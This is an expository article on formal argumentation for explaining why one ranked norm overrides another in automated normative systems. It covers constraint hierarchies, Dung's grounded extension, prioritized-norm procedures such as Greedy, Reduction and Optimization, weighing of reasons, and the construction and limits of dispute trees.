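# Explaining why one norm overrode another: argumentation and dispute trees in automated normative systems

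## Conflicting norms and arguments that attack each other

An automated normative system is a computer program that applies rules about what people or machines ought to do. These rules often conflict, and a common solution is to rank them and apply the higher-ranked one. But one more fact can then reverse a verdict, and the person affected may not see why. One way to explain the reversal is formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that models reasoning as arguments that attack one another. It presents the verdict as an exchange between a proponent and an opponent, in a diagram called a dispute tree.

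A small example from road traffic shows the problem. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024), in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, work with three rules, given here from least to most important:

1. Drivers should generally not overtake another car.
2. If the other car appears obstructed, they should overtake it.
3. If the other car is in a danger zone, they should not overtake it.

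A driver comes up behind a car that is stuck behind a fallen branch. The driver knows rule 2 and expects the verdict "overtake". But the system has also recorded that the car is in a danger zone, so the verdict is "do not overtake". Fungwacharakorn and colleagues call this preemption, where a higher-level norm overrides a lower-level one as more information comes in. They argue that such a reversal can erode trust in the system if it is left unexplained. This concern motivates their work, but they do not test it.

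A copy of rule 3 would answer the question "why may I not overtake?", so the driver would probably ask why they must hold back *even though the car ahead is obstructed*. In *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, van Berkel and Straßer start from questions of this form to explain duties, because norms conflict so easily. Their example is a driver who asks why passing on the left is permitted despite a duty to drive on the right. A good answer has to explain both why the permission holds and why the contrary duty does not currently apply.

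### Norms, obligations and situations

A norm is a rule about what ought or ought not to be the case, usually under a condition. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) divides a norm into four parts: an agent who holds it, a behaviour, a context, and a status, which is "obligatory", "optional" or "impermissible". In rule 2, the behaviour is overtaking, the context is an obstructed car and the status is "obligatory". Two norms conflict in a context when they cover the same behaviour there and their statuses cannot both hold. Rules 2 and 3 therefore conflict only when a car is both obstructed and in a danger zone, so a driver could follow both rules for years without noticing the conflict.

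A norm is always in the rulebook, but an obligation arises when the facts of a case meet the norm's condition. Logicians call this *detaching* the obligation from the norm. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of "ought", defines the other basic terms from obligation (summarised in Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2018, *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*). If O*p* means "*p* is obligatory", then *p* is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (O¬*p*), and permitted when it is not forbidden (¬O¬*p*).

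Permission in this sense is only the absence of a prohibition, so it is called weak permission. Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that weak permission is inadequate when several authorities make rules. If a higher authority permits something, a lower authority can no longer prohibit it, and only a permission that someone has issued can override a prohibition in this way.

The last basic term is the situation, written Π, which is the set of facts known about the case. The stranded driver reasons from Π = {obstructed}, while the system uses Π = {obstructed, danger zone}. Both may be correctly applying the same three rules in the same order.

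In normative reasoning, unlike ordinary deduction, a new fact can overturn a conclusion. "Overtake" follows from the smaller of the two situations above but not from the larger one, whereas a theorem that follows from five axioms still follows when someone adds a sixth. Reasoning whose conclusions can be overturned in this way is called *defeasible*. Lawyers have long been familiar with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1951 of conditions that can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the case meets the standard definition of a contract. Judges have to decide on the incomplete set of facts that the two parties present.

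"Ought" can express a weaker, *prima facie* obligation, which holds unless something defeats it, or a stronger, *all-things-considered* obligation, which has survived every objection. Beirlaen and Straßer (2018), in *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, use conditional norms to express prima facie obligations and treat all-things-considered obligations as the output of the reasoning. Rule 2 gives the driver a prima facie obligation to overtake, which the driver has mistaken for an all-things-considered one.

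### Override, exception, violation and clash

A norm can fail to settle a case in several ways, and an explanation that mixes them up will mislead.

The overtaking case is an override by rank, meaning that rule 3 beats rule 2 only because it is higher in the order. Neither rule's condition is a special case of the other's, since many cars move freely through danger zones and many get stuck on safe roads. The two conditions alone therefore don't determine which rule should win.

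An exception by specificity is different because the norms' conditions determine which one prevails. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot imagine regulations for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if the cottage is by the sea, there may be one. Seaside cottages are a subset of cottages, so the narrower rule is an exception to the broader one. An owner with a fence by the sea has not violated the ban, because it does not apply there.

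The same regulations contain another clause: if there is a fence, it must be white. This clause does not lift the ban as the seaside clause does, though the two are worded similarly. Someone inland who puts up a white fence complies with the colour rule but still violates the ban, and Prakken and Sergot note that any fine for the violation remains due. A norm about what ought to be done once another norm has been violated is called a contrary-to-duty norm. In the well-known example of the gentle murderer, one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently, which does not make gentle killing permissible.

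van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, have a useful pair of words for the contrast. Another norm can *cancel* an obligation, whereas a violation only *overshadows* it. For the person asking why, the gap between the two is large. The seaside owner should hear "you were free to do this". The inland owner should hear "you should not have done this, and given that you did, here is what you owe".

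Finally, two norms can conflict without either overriding the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a university that requires a certified photocopy of every applicant's passport, then discovers that Chinese law, in their example, forbids making one. An applicant with a Chinese passport is subject to both norms, and nothing in the example ranks one above the other. People have long disagreed about whether such dilemmas are possible. Pigozzi and van der Torre place Kant among those who find them inconsistent and Sartre among those who accept them. Deontic logics also differ on this, since the standard one has an axiom that rules out O*p* together with O¬*p*, and many alternatives drop it. The same problem would arise if road rules 2 and 3 had equal rank. Overtaking would then be neither obligatory nor forbidden for a car that is both obstructed and in a danger zone.

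### Where ranks come from

*Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* lists three traditional legal criteria for deciding which of two conflicting norms prevails. Under *lex superior*, the norm higher in the legal hierarchy prevails, under *lex specialis* the special norm prevails over the general one, and under *lex posterior* the later norm prevails over the earlier. Olson and colleagues report that researchers who build systems of interacting software agents have adopted all three as heuristics.

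In their domestic example, your sister said "Do not help me cook" weeks ago and has just said "Help me cook these vegetables". The second instruction is both later and more specific, so two criteria favour it and you help her. If she had instead asked for help with the vegetables first and later banned all help with cooking, recency would favour the ban and specificity would favour the request. The criteria themselves must then be ranked, and a system that applies them one after another has a ranking built in, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

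Olson and colleagues also found that a specific norm sometimes appears to override a general one when the two don't conflict. For example, "You must cook on Monday" doesn't conflict with "Helping cook in the morning is optional", because any way of cooking satisfies the duty, so it never required helping. The usual analysis nonetheless treats the second, narrower norm as overriding the first on Monday morning. A ban on cooking, however, covers every way of cooking, so allowing one of them does make an exception. Explanations that say the more specific norm won may therefore describe a conflict that didn't exist.

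In the overtaking case, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues take the order as given. They supply no dates or issuing authorities for the rules, and specificity cannot decide between rules 2 and 3. The order looks sensible, but it rests on a judgement, made before any reasoning starts, that danger matters more than delay.

### Attack, defence and the grounded extension

Once norms and ranks have produced competing reasons, a system must determine which reasons stand. The standard tool comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung starts from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" and formalizes it using an *abstract argumentation framework*, which consists of a set of arguments and a relation recording which argument attacks which. The framework does not represent what the arguments are about, so one can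 draw it with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks.

A few definitions do the work:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The *grounded extension* is the set one gets by taking the unattacked arguments, adding whatever they defend, then adding whatever the enlarged set defends, and so on until nothing new comes in.

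In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

Suppose there are three arguments, where *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*. Nothing attacks *c*, so the empty set defends it, and F(∅) = {*c*}. The only attacker of *a* is *b*, which *c* attacks, so {*c*} also defends *a*, and F({*c*}) = {*a*, *c*}. Applying F again adds nothing, because no argument attacks *c* and so *b* cannot be defended. The grounded extension is therefore {*a*, *c*}. The set {*a*} is not even admissible, because *a* does not attack *b*.

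The return of *a* is called *reinstatement*: an attacked argument becomes acceptable again because its attacker is defeated. In the driving example, *a* is the general ban on overtaking, *b* is the obstruction rule and *c* is the danger-zone rule. While nobody knows about the danger zone, the framework contains only *a* and *b*, so the grounded extension is {*b*} and the driver's expectation is right. When *c* is added, *b* drops out of the extension and *a* returns.

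Dung's definitions build in reinstatement, so a displaced norm returns when the norm that displaced it is defeated. This matters little for the road rules, since *c* forbids overtaking anyway, but it matters in an example from Pigozzi and van der Torre. An admissions committee must treat all applications equally. If an applicant has committed hate speech, a stronger norm requires the committee to drop equal treatment and refuse the status of prospective student. If the applicant has already answered for the offence in court, a still stronger norm grants the status. Reinstatement then brings back equal treatment as well, although the strongest norm concerns only the applicant's status. This happens because the middle norm imposed both requirements, and defeating it removes both. Many people will find that result right here, but Pigozzi and van der Torre also cite earlier work by van der Torre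 and Tan, who accepted this kind of reinstatement for prima facie obligations and rejected it for obligations under uncertainty.

Argumentation graphs also use the same arrow for every attack, and the arrow itself doesn't show whether a norm was cancelled or violated. Beirlaen and Straßer consider house rules under which there ought to be no dog, but there ought to be a warning sign if there is one. Suppose there is a dog and it is not going to leave. In their framework, this fact attacks the argument for "no dog" because nobody can act on that obligation any more, so only the duty to put up a sign survives. That seems right as advice about what to do next. But Prakken and Sergot insist that violating an obligation does not make it inapplicable, and the owner may still owe a fine.

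### Why a framework without cycles has one answer

Attacks can also form a cycle. Dung illustrates this with a stock example called the Nixon diamond, in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, so neither is unattacked and the grounded extension is empty. A less cautious reasoner could look for *preferred extensions*, which are admissible sets that cannot grow any further, and would find two, one for each argument. Beirlaen and Straßer handle equally strong conflicting obligations cautiously. The arguments for the obligations attack each other, and the system concludes neither.

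A further argument can break a cycle of attacks. In another of Dung's examples, two people from warring countries each blame the other's government for blocking talks by refusing recognition, so their arguments attack each other. Then one speaker adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. Nobody replies, so the new argument is unattacked. It defeats the opposing argument, and the speaker's first argument can now be accepted.

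A finite framework without cycles cannot produce rival answers. Dung proves this by contradiction. Suppose the grounded extension leaves some argument *x* undecided, so that it neither contains *x* nor attacks it. Since the extension does not defend *x*, there must be an attacker *y* of *x* that the extension does not attack. *y* cannot belong to the extension, because the extension would then attack *x*, so *y* is undecided too. By the same reasoning, *y* has an undecided attacker, and so on without end. In a finite framework, such a chain must eventually repeat an argument, which creates a cycle. So if there are no cycles, every argument is either in the grounded extension or attacked by it.

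That leaves no room for a second extension. Every preferred extension contains the grounded one, and any argument added to it would be one that the grounded extension attacks, so the larger set would not be conflict-free. (For infinite frameworks Dung requires that no endless sequence of attackers exists, a condition called *well-foundedness*.)

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' framework for ranked norms meets this condition by design. An argument can attack another only if it uses all the other's facts and at least one more. Because every attacker uses more facts than its target, a path of attacks can never return to its starting point. The stranded car case therefore always produces the same set of accepted arguments.

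## How ranked norms produce a verdict

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' framework builds arguments from norms, which are written as logical formulas and sorted into levels with the most important first. This format, a *constraint hierarchy*, determines what is obligatory and what is forbidden before anyone defines attacks between arguments.

### Hard and soft rules

A constraint is a condition that a solution to a problem should satisfy. A solution must satisfy every hard constraint, but a program may drop soft ones when it cannot satisfy all the constraints. Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson described constraint hierarchies in 1992 as a way to handle soft constraints of unequal importance. Hosobe and Satoh explain in *A Soft Constraint-Based Framework for Ethical Reasoning* that the original version uses an error function that returns zero when a solution satisfies a constraint exactly and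 a larger number the further it falls short.

In their example, a job-recommendation company has two datasets, and the law lets it use the second only for analysis. That rule is a hard constraint, so a company that wants to make recommendations must use the first dataset, whatever its ethical norms, which are soft constraints, favour. Eight options remain, which differ in the route the data take and the process that handles them. A route through a computer inside the European Union is better for privacy, and one outside it is better for efficiency. The ranking matters only for choosing among these options. If privacy ranks above efficiency, the data stay inside the EU in both directions.

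Fungwacharakorn and colleagues simplify the original by treating each norm as either satisfied or not, and by moving the hard constraints into a separate *background theory*, T₀. This leaves the hierarchy H = ⟨H₁, …, Hₗ⟩, where H₁ is the most important level.

The definition of obligation also covers only consequences that T₀ and the facts leave open. Moving the danger-zone rule into T₀ would make "do not overtake" follow from T₀ and the facts whenever the car was in a danger zone. The rule would then have no exceptions, so the system would have no override to explain.

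### Finding the best sub-base

Let *p* stand for "the other car is in a danger zone", *q* for "the other car appears obstructed" and *r* for "overtake". The background theory is empty, and the three road rules become

H = ⟨{p → ¬r}, {q → r}, {¬r}⟩

The danger-zone rule comes first here because it is the most important. If the facts include both *p* and *q*, the three formulas contradict one another, so something has to go. The following definitions settle what goes:

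- A *sub-base* of H is what is left after dropping some norms, or none, from its levels.
- A sub-base is *consistent* with a situation Π if its norms, the facts in Π and T₀ do not contradict one another.
- The *local preference* compares two sub-bases level by level from the top. At the first level where they differ, the one with the larger set of norms is better. "Larger" means that it contains all the other's norms on that level and at least one more.
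- A consequence is *obligatory* if every best sub-base consistent with Π implies it, together with Π and T₀. It is *forbidden* if every one of them implies its negation.

A best sub-base is one that no other consistent sub-base beats. Three norms give eight sub-bases, listed here from best to worst, with what each implies about overtaking in two situations:

| Sub-base | Norms kept | Π = {q} | Π = {p, q} |
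|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | p → ¬r, q → r, ¬r | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| δ₁ | p → ¬r, q → r | **r** | inconsistent |
| δ₂ | p → ¬r, ¬r | ¬r | **¬r** |
| δ₃ | p → ¬r | neither | ¬r |
| δ₄ | q → r, ¬r | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| δ₅ | q → r | r | r |
| δ₆ | ¬r | ¬r | ¬r |
| δ₇ | none | neither | neither |

The driver who knows only that the car is obstructed is in the situation {q}. The full set δ₀ is out, because *q* and q → r give *r*, which contradicts the general ban ¬r. The next best is δ₁, which drops the general ban and implies *r*, so overtaking is obligatory. In the system's situation, {p, q}, δ₁ fails as well, since its two norms now give both *r* and ¬r. The best consistent sub-base is δ₂, and overtaking is forbidden. (In their text, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues count δ₄ as consistent with {p, q}, though their table correctly marks it as inconsistent. The verdict is the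 same either way.)

The table also shows how a new fact reverses a verdict. Adding a fact can make a consistent sub-base inconsistent, but cannot make an inconsistent one consistent. An existing obligation or prohibition can therefore be reversed only when the new fact eliminates a best sub-base. Learning *q* eliminates δ₀, and learning *p* after that eliminates δ₁. If a driver learns about the danger zone first, the verdict is "do not overtake", because all three norms are consistent with {p}, and it does not change when the driver learns about the obstruction. Both orders lead to the same final verdict, but the driver sees a reversal only when *q* comes first.

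A higher norm outranks any number of lower ones, so δ₃, which keeps only the danger-zone rule, ranks above δ₄, which keeps both of the others. If two norms on the same level conflict, one set can keep the first and another set the second. Neither set contains the other, so both can be best, and the verdict may be neither "obligatory" nor "forbidden".

The arrow in these formulas is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, so p → ¬r is equivalent to r → ¬p. In the situation {q}, the best sub-base implies r and therefore also ¬p. By the definition above, it is then "obligatory" that the car is not in a danger zone. This doesn't affect the verdict on overtaking, but it would puzzle users of a system that listed everything it counted as obligatory.

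### The cost of the search

Thirty norms have more than a billion sub-bases, but a program does not need to list them. When every level holds a single norm, the program needs only one pass from the top, keeping each norm consistent with the facts and the norms already kept, and dropping the rest. For {p, q}, it keeps p → ¬r, drops q → r and keeps ¬r, which is δ₂.

Levels with several norms are harder to handle. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues equate finding the best sub-bases with Partial MaxSAT, a known problem in which a program must satisfy certain formulas and as many of the others as possible. Its yes-or-no version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though specialized solvers exist.

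Partial MaxSAT does not exactly match the local preference, because it maximizes the number of norms kept, whereas the local preference compares sets of norms by inclusion. Suppose one level holds norms *a*, *b* and *c*, and *a* conflicts with each of the other two. A solver selects {b, c} because it is the larger set. Under the local preference, both {a} and {b, c} are best, because neither contains the other. A system that used only the solver's answer could therefore report an obligation that follows from {b, c} but not from {a}, which is not an obligation under the definition.

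### When one norm triggers another

In the road example, every norm depends directly on the facts. But often following one norm creates the condition for another, and then the rule "the higher norm wins" no longer determines a single verdict.

Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, show this with a puzzle from the philosopher John Horty. Corporal O'Reilly has standing orders from three officers:

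- The Captain (rank 1): in winter, turn the heat on.
- The Major (rank 2): in winter, keep the window closed.
- The Colonel (rank 3): whenever the heat is on, open the window.

It is winter, and O'Reilly cannot obey all three norms. Liao and colleagues describe three established procedures for deciding what to do. Each respects the ranking in some sense, but all three give different answers.

**Greedy** repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition already holds, unless the result would contradict something already accepted. At the start, only the conditions of the Captain's and the Major's orders hold, since the heat is not yet on. Greedy applies the Major's order first, so the window stays closed. It then applies the Captain's, so the heat goes on. The condition of the Colonel's order now holds, but Greedy can't apply it because opening the window would contradict the earlier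 result.

**Reduction** guesses the final outcome and tests the guess. Suppose the guess is "heat on, window open". The conditions of all three orders then hold, so Reduction removes the conditions and runs Greedy on the unconditional orders: heat on (rank 1), window closed (rank 2), window open (rank 3). Greedy now picks the open window first, rejects the closed one and turns the heat on. This result matches the guess, so Reduction accepts the guess. The guess "heat on, window closed" leads to the same three unconditional orders and the same result, so Reduction rejects that guess because it doesn't match.

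**Optimization** first selects a set of norms that O'Reilly can obey together, going down the ranks without checking whether their conditions already hold. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heat is off, and then the Major's. Adding the Captain's order would turn the heat on and require the window to be both open and closed, so Optimization leaves it out, and the only resulting obligation is that the window be closed.

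| Procedure | What O'Reilly ought to do | Whose order gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heat on, window closed | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | heat on, window open | the Major's |
| Optimization | window closed | the Captain's |

Greedy is based on rank but still sets aside the Colonel's order, because that order did not yet apply when the window question came up. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the same pattern looks worse. You are going to a party. Your mother, whose word counts most, says that if you drink, you must not drive. Your best friend says that if you go, you should drive everyone. An acquaintance, whose word counts least, says that if you go, you should have a drink. Under Greedy, you ought to drink and drive. Under Reduction, you ought to drink and not drive.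 Optimization drops the acquaintance's request, so you ought to drive.

Constraint hierarchies agree with Optimization in both examples but also support extra conclusions. With the mother's norm ranked highest, the friend's next and the acquaintance's last, the best sub-base consistent with going to the party keeps the first two norms and drops the third. It implies that you should drive. Because conditionals can also be applied backwards (contraposition), it also implies that you should not drink, which Optimization leaves open. In the O'Reilly example, the corresponding extra conclusion is that the heat should stay off. Liao and colleagues deliberately exclude such backward conclusions and let a system use only the commands that someone has given.

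These cases also show that it can take more than one norm to override another. The acquaintance's request fails because the two higher-ranked norms together rule it out, although neither your mother nor your friend said whether you should drink. An explanation that named only one of those norms would be incomplete.

### Weakest link and last link

Liao and colleagues translate the three procedures into arguments, which are chains of norms that start from a known fact. O'Reilly has one argument for opening the window, which goes from winter to heat to open window through norms ranked 1 and 3. The opposing argument goes directly from winter to closed window through a norm ranked 2. The two arguments attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and the ranks determine which attack succeeds. A successful attack is called a *defeat*.

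To compare the arguments, a system needs a rule for getting from the ranks of norms to the strength of a chain:

- Under the *weakest-link* principle, a chain is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm. The chain for opening the window has strength 1 and loses to the closed window's 2.
- Under the *last-link* principle, only the final norm counts. The chain for opening the window has strength 3 and wins.

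Weakest link thus gives the same answer as Greedy, and last link gives the same answer as Reduction. Liao and colleagues prove that this holds whenever no two norms have the same rank.

Optimization requires the weakest-link principle, which judges an argument by its lowest-ranked norm, and some extra defeats. In O'Reilly's case, the Captain's norm is the weakest in the losing chain. The argument for a closed window therefore defeats that chain and also the shorter argument for turning the heat on, although a closed window does not conflict with having the heat on.

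Sometimes even this is not enough. Suppose that *a* holds, that a norm of rank 1 leads from *a* to *b*, and that norms of rank 2 and 3 lead from *b* to *c* and to ¬c. Optimization drops the rank-1 norm, because following it would bring the two stronger norms into conflict, and nothing is obligatory. But every argument uses the rank-1 norm, so no other argument is available to defeat them. Liao and colleagues add an auxiliary argument that defeats them all. This gives the right output, but the auxiliary argument is not based on any norm or fact, so an explanation that followed the attacks would reach a move with no content.

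The weakest-link principle also has a simple and a refined version, which differ when two arguments share a norm. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a norm of rank 1 leads to *a*, from which a norm of rank 3 leads to *b* and one of rank 2 leads to ¬*b*. In the simple version, both arguments have strength 1 because they share the first norm, so they defeat each other. The refined version ignores shared norms and compares 3 with 2, so *b* wins. Liao and colleagues use the refined version. Beirlaen and Straßer use the simple one in their system for ranked obligations, and note that measuring an argument's strength differently, such as by its last or strongest link, can change the outcome.

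### Choosing between them

The choice depends partly on what a rank means. On what Pardo and colleagues call the *prescriptive* reading, ranks give the order in which to apply the norms, as Greedy does. On their *descriptive* reading, a rank indicates how desirable it is that a norm is applied, which fits last link better. An officer's rank seems closer to the descriptive reading, since the Colonel's authority does not depend on whose order takes effect first.

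The choice between weakest link and last link also depends on the subject matter. Pardo and colleagues repeat a standard example in which a professor snores in the library. Snoring counts as misbehaviour, people who misbehave lose access, and professors have access. Suppose these rules have ranks 1, 3 and 2. Under weakest link the professor stays, because the rule that classes snoring as misbehaviour has the lowest rank. Under last link the professor has to leave, because the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors. Last link seems natural if the ranks express how important each rule is. If they express how sure someone is that each step holds, a doubtful first step ought to weaken everything built on it, which favours weakest link. Pardo and colleagues report that Prakken and Sartor favour last link for legal reasoning, while other researchers choose weakest link for handling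 inconsistent information.

With last link, however, Reduction may produce several verdicts or none. When all ranks differ, Greedy and Optimization always produce exactly one, because defeats based on the refined weakest link never form a cycle. Liao and colleagues give an example in which *a* holds and there are four norms: from *a* to *b* (rank 1), from *a* to ¬*b* (rank 2), from *b* to *c* (rank 3) and from *c* back to *b* (rank 4). If one guesses that *b* and *c* hold, the rank-4 norm supports *b* and defeats ¬*b*. If one guesses ¬*b*, neither of the two strongest norms applies, and the rank-2 norm for ¬*b* defeats the rank-1 norm for *b*. Both guesses pass the test, though in the first *b* and *c* support each other in a circle. In another of their examples no guess passes, so there is no verdict to explain. Reduction and Optimization also require a lot of computation for large sets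 of norms, whereas Greedy is efficient. Liao and colleagues do not call any of the three correct and treat the choice as dependent on the application.

The match between Greedy and weakest link breaks down when norms can tie in rank. Pardo and colleagues prove that, once ties are possible, no way of assigning attacks can both reproduce a Greedy-style logic and satisfy *context independence*, the principle that whether one argument attacks another depends only on the rules in those two arguments and the ranks of those rules. A diagram faithful to such a logic might therefore contain an arrow that depends on a norm in neither of the arguments it connects, which makes the arrow hard to explain on its own.

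### Arguing about the ranking

So far the ranks have been fixed inputs, but in law they are often part of the dispute. *Argument-based extended logic programming with defeasible priorities* (Prakken and Sartor, 1997) describes a system that builds arguments about them. Some of its rules conclude that "norm *x* takes priority over norm *y*". These conclusions need support like any others, and other arguments can defeat them.

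If a sister asks for help with the vegetables and later bans all help with cooking, one argument gives the ban priority because it is more recent, and another gives the request priority because it is more specific. A third argument may conclude that specificity counts for more than recency.

This is circular, because one needs the ranking to tell which arguments win, and the ranking comes from the winning arguments. Prakken and Sartor avoid the circle by working in stages, much as one builds a grounded extension. They start with the arguments that survive without priorities, use the priorities these establish to settle further conflicts, and continue until nothing changes. In the kitchen, nothing opposes the third argument, so it stands and gives the argument from specificity priority over the argument from recency. The request then takes priority over the ban, and you help.

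*Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* builds the same idea into Dung's abstract frameworks. An argument can express a preference between two other arguments, and so cancel the less preferred argument's attack on the preferred one without attacking the less preferred argument itself. People can then dispute preferences within the same framework.

A constraint hierarchy cannot represent such arguments, because the order of its levels is not itself a formula in any level. The stranded driver can learn from the hierarchy that the danger-zone rule ranks above the obstruction rule. If the driver asks why, or objects that an ambulance should be an exception, whoever set the order has to answer.

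### Ranking and weighing

Conflicts between reasons can also be settled by weights instead of ranks. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a theory by the ethicist Tucker in which each reason has two weights. Its *justifying* weight helps to make an option permissible, and its *requiring* weight counts against the alternatives. An option is permissible against a rival if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the rival's total requiring weight. It is permissible overall if it passes this test against every rival.

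A reason's justifying weight can differ from its requiring weight. Avoiding severe burns justifies staying out of a burning building but does not require it. On Tucker's numbers, if the only choice is between rescuing a child from the fire and standing by, both are therefore permissible. Tucker's case also includes a third option, keeping a promise to meet a friend at a café. This makes standing by impermissible, because the promise has a requiring weight of 25 and standing by has no justifying weight against it. The rescue and keeping the promise are both permissible. The constraint hierarchy does not distinguish the two kinds of weight, because each norm in it only favours *r* or ¬r.

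Yu and colleagues apply the method to child custody, where judges have discretion by design. In their invented case, the child has a closer bond with the father (justifying weight 7, requiring weight 3), and the mother lives in a better school district (justifying weight 6, requiring weight 2). Custody for the father is permissible because 7 is at least 2, and custody for the mother is permissible because 6 is at least 3. The model selects the father because his margin is larger (7 − 2 = 5, compared with 6 − 3 = 3 for the mother).

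Weights add up, so several minor reasons can outweigh a major one, which a constraint hierarchy doesn't allow. Adding weights suits a custody decision better than a danger zone, where most people would not want a long enough list of inconveniences to justify overtaking. Explaining an override by rank requires one comparison between levels, whereas explaining the custody decision requires accounting for the exact numbers. If the school's justifying weight were 9 instead of 6, the mother would get custody, so a parent who asked for reasons would need to know why it was 6. Yu and colleagues present their weights only to illustrate how the method works.

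## How a dispute tree is built and what it proves

Once a system has turned its norms into arguments that attack one another, it can compute the grounded extension, which lists the accepted arguments but not the reasons for accepting them. A dispute tree gives those reasons for one argument at a time. It sets out the attacks on the argument, the replies to those attacks, the attacks on the replies and so on, as moves by two imaginary players, a proponent who defends the argument and an opponent who attacks it.

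### Building the tree

To build a dispute tree for an argument *a*:

1. Write *a* at the root, as a proponent move.
2. Under each proponent move, add every argument that attacks it, each as a separate opponent move.
3. Under each opponent move, add at most one argument that attacks it, as a proponent move.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new moves until there is nothing to add.

The opponent must make every possible attack, but the proponent makes only one reply to each, even if several are available. An argument can appear more than once, for example when it answers two different attacks. The tree's *defence set* contains all the arguments that the proponent uses in it.

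Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005) developed these trees in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation* as a step towards an algorithm that could take a belief and find assumptions with which to defend it. The tree describes what a successful search has to find. In *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Čyras, Fan and colleagues credit the idea to that work and to a 2007 paper by Dung, Mancarella and Toni, and define the trees for any abstract argumentation framework.

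These definitions require *exactly* one reply to each attack, so an argument has no tree if every line of defence runs into an attack that nothing can answer. Čyras, Satoh and Toni, in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, allow *at most* one, as in step 3, because they also want trees for arguments that fail. But then the proponent could simply stop replying, so they need two more definitions:

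- A dispute tree is *admissible* if the proponent answers every opponent move and no argument is both a proponent move and an opponent move.
- A dispute tree is *maximal* if the proponent leaves an opponent move unanswered only when nothing attacks it.

Every admissible tree is maximal because it has no unanswered opponent moves. A maximal tree that isn't admissible can end with an attack that nobody can answer.

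### Why an admissible tree shows that an argument is acceptable

If a tree is admissible, its defence set is admissible in Dung's sense: its members don't attack one another, and they counter-attack every attacker.

Every argument *x* in the defence set is a proponent move somewhere in the tree, so any argument *y* that attacks *x* appears below it as an opponent move. Below *y* there is a reply *z*, which attacks *y* and belongs to the defence set, so the set counter-attacks *y*. If *y* also belonged to the defence set, it would be both a proponent move and an opponent move, which an admissible tree rules out. So no member of the set attacks another.

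Conversely, if *a* belongs to some admissible set, the proponent can take every reply from that set, which produces an admissible tree for *a*. Dung, Mancarella and Toni proved both directions. The tree covers only attacks in the framework, so an unrecorded fact could still overturn the result.

### Disputes that never end

In the Nixon diamond, the Quaker argument (Nixon is a pacifist) and the Republican argument (he is not) attack each other. A dispute tree for the Quaker argument starts with that argument, followed by the Republican argument as an attack and the Quaker argument again as the reply, and the two alternate forever. The tree is admissible because the proponent answers every attack and never uses the opponent's argument. The Republican argument also has an admissible tree, built the same way. Dung and colleagues call admissibility "credulous" because two people can admissibly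 hold contrary beliefs.

An admissible tree shows that its root argument belongs to the grounded extension only if the tree is also finite. In the Nixon diamond, both arguments have admissible trees, but the grounded extension is empty. In a finite admissible tree, every branch ends with a proponent argument that nothing attacks. These unattacked arguments are in the grounded extension from the start, and they attack the opponent arguments directly above them. A proponent argument higher up joins the extension once arguments already in it attack all its attackers, and this repeats up to the root. Čyras, Fan and colleagues therefore call a finite admissible tree *grounded*, and state that every argument in the grounded extension has one.

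Dung and colleagues prove that a finite tree in which the proponent answers every opponent move also needs no check for arguments used by both players. Suppose that *x* were a proponent move in one place and an opponent move in another. The proponent answers the opponent's *x* with some *z*. Since *z* attacks *x*, it must also appear as an opponent move below the proponent's *x*. Both players therefore use *z*, one level further down in each place. The same reasoning produces another shared argument below *z*, and so on without end, which is impossible in a finite tree.

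An endless tree, however, doesn't show that an argument is outside the grounded extension, because the same argument may also have a finite tree. Suppose someone adds an unattacked argument that Nixon was never a Republican. The proponent can still answer the Republican argument with the Quaker argument and repeat the exchange forever, but can also answer it with the new argument, which ends the dispute. This problem doesn't arise for the ranked norms of Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, because their frameworks have no cycles and so every branch must end.

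### Why a lost dispute does not prove rejection

A tree can mislead even without cycles. Suppose *b* attacks *a*, *c* and *d* both attack *b*, and *e* attacks *c*. Nothing attacks *d* or *e*.

The grounded extension starts with *d* and *e*. Since *d* attacks *b*, the only attacker of *a*, the extension then takes in *a* and stops at {*a*, *d*, *e*}. So *a* is accepted. But it has two maximal trees, because the proponent can answer *b* in two ways:

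| Reply to *b* | Tree, from the root | Who moves last |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | *a* ← *b* ← *d* | the proponent |
| *c* | *a* ← *b* ← *c* ← *e* | the opponent |

The tree with *d* is admissible and finite, and proves that *a* is acceptable. The tree with *c* shows only that *c* was a bad reply. Someone who saw just this tree would wrongly conclude that *a* is defeated, even though every attack in it is real and the proponent replied whenever a reply was available.

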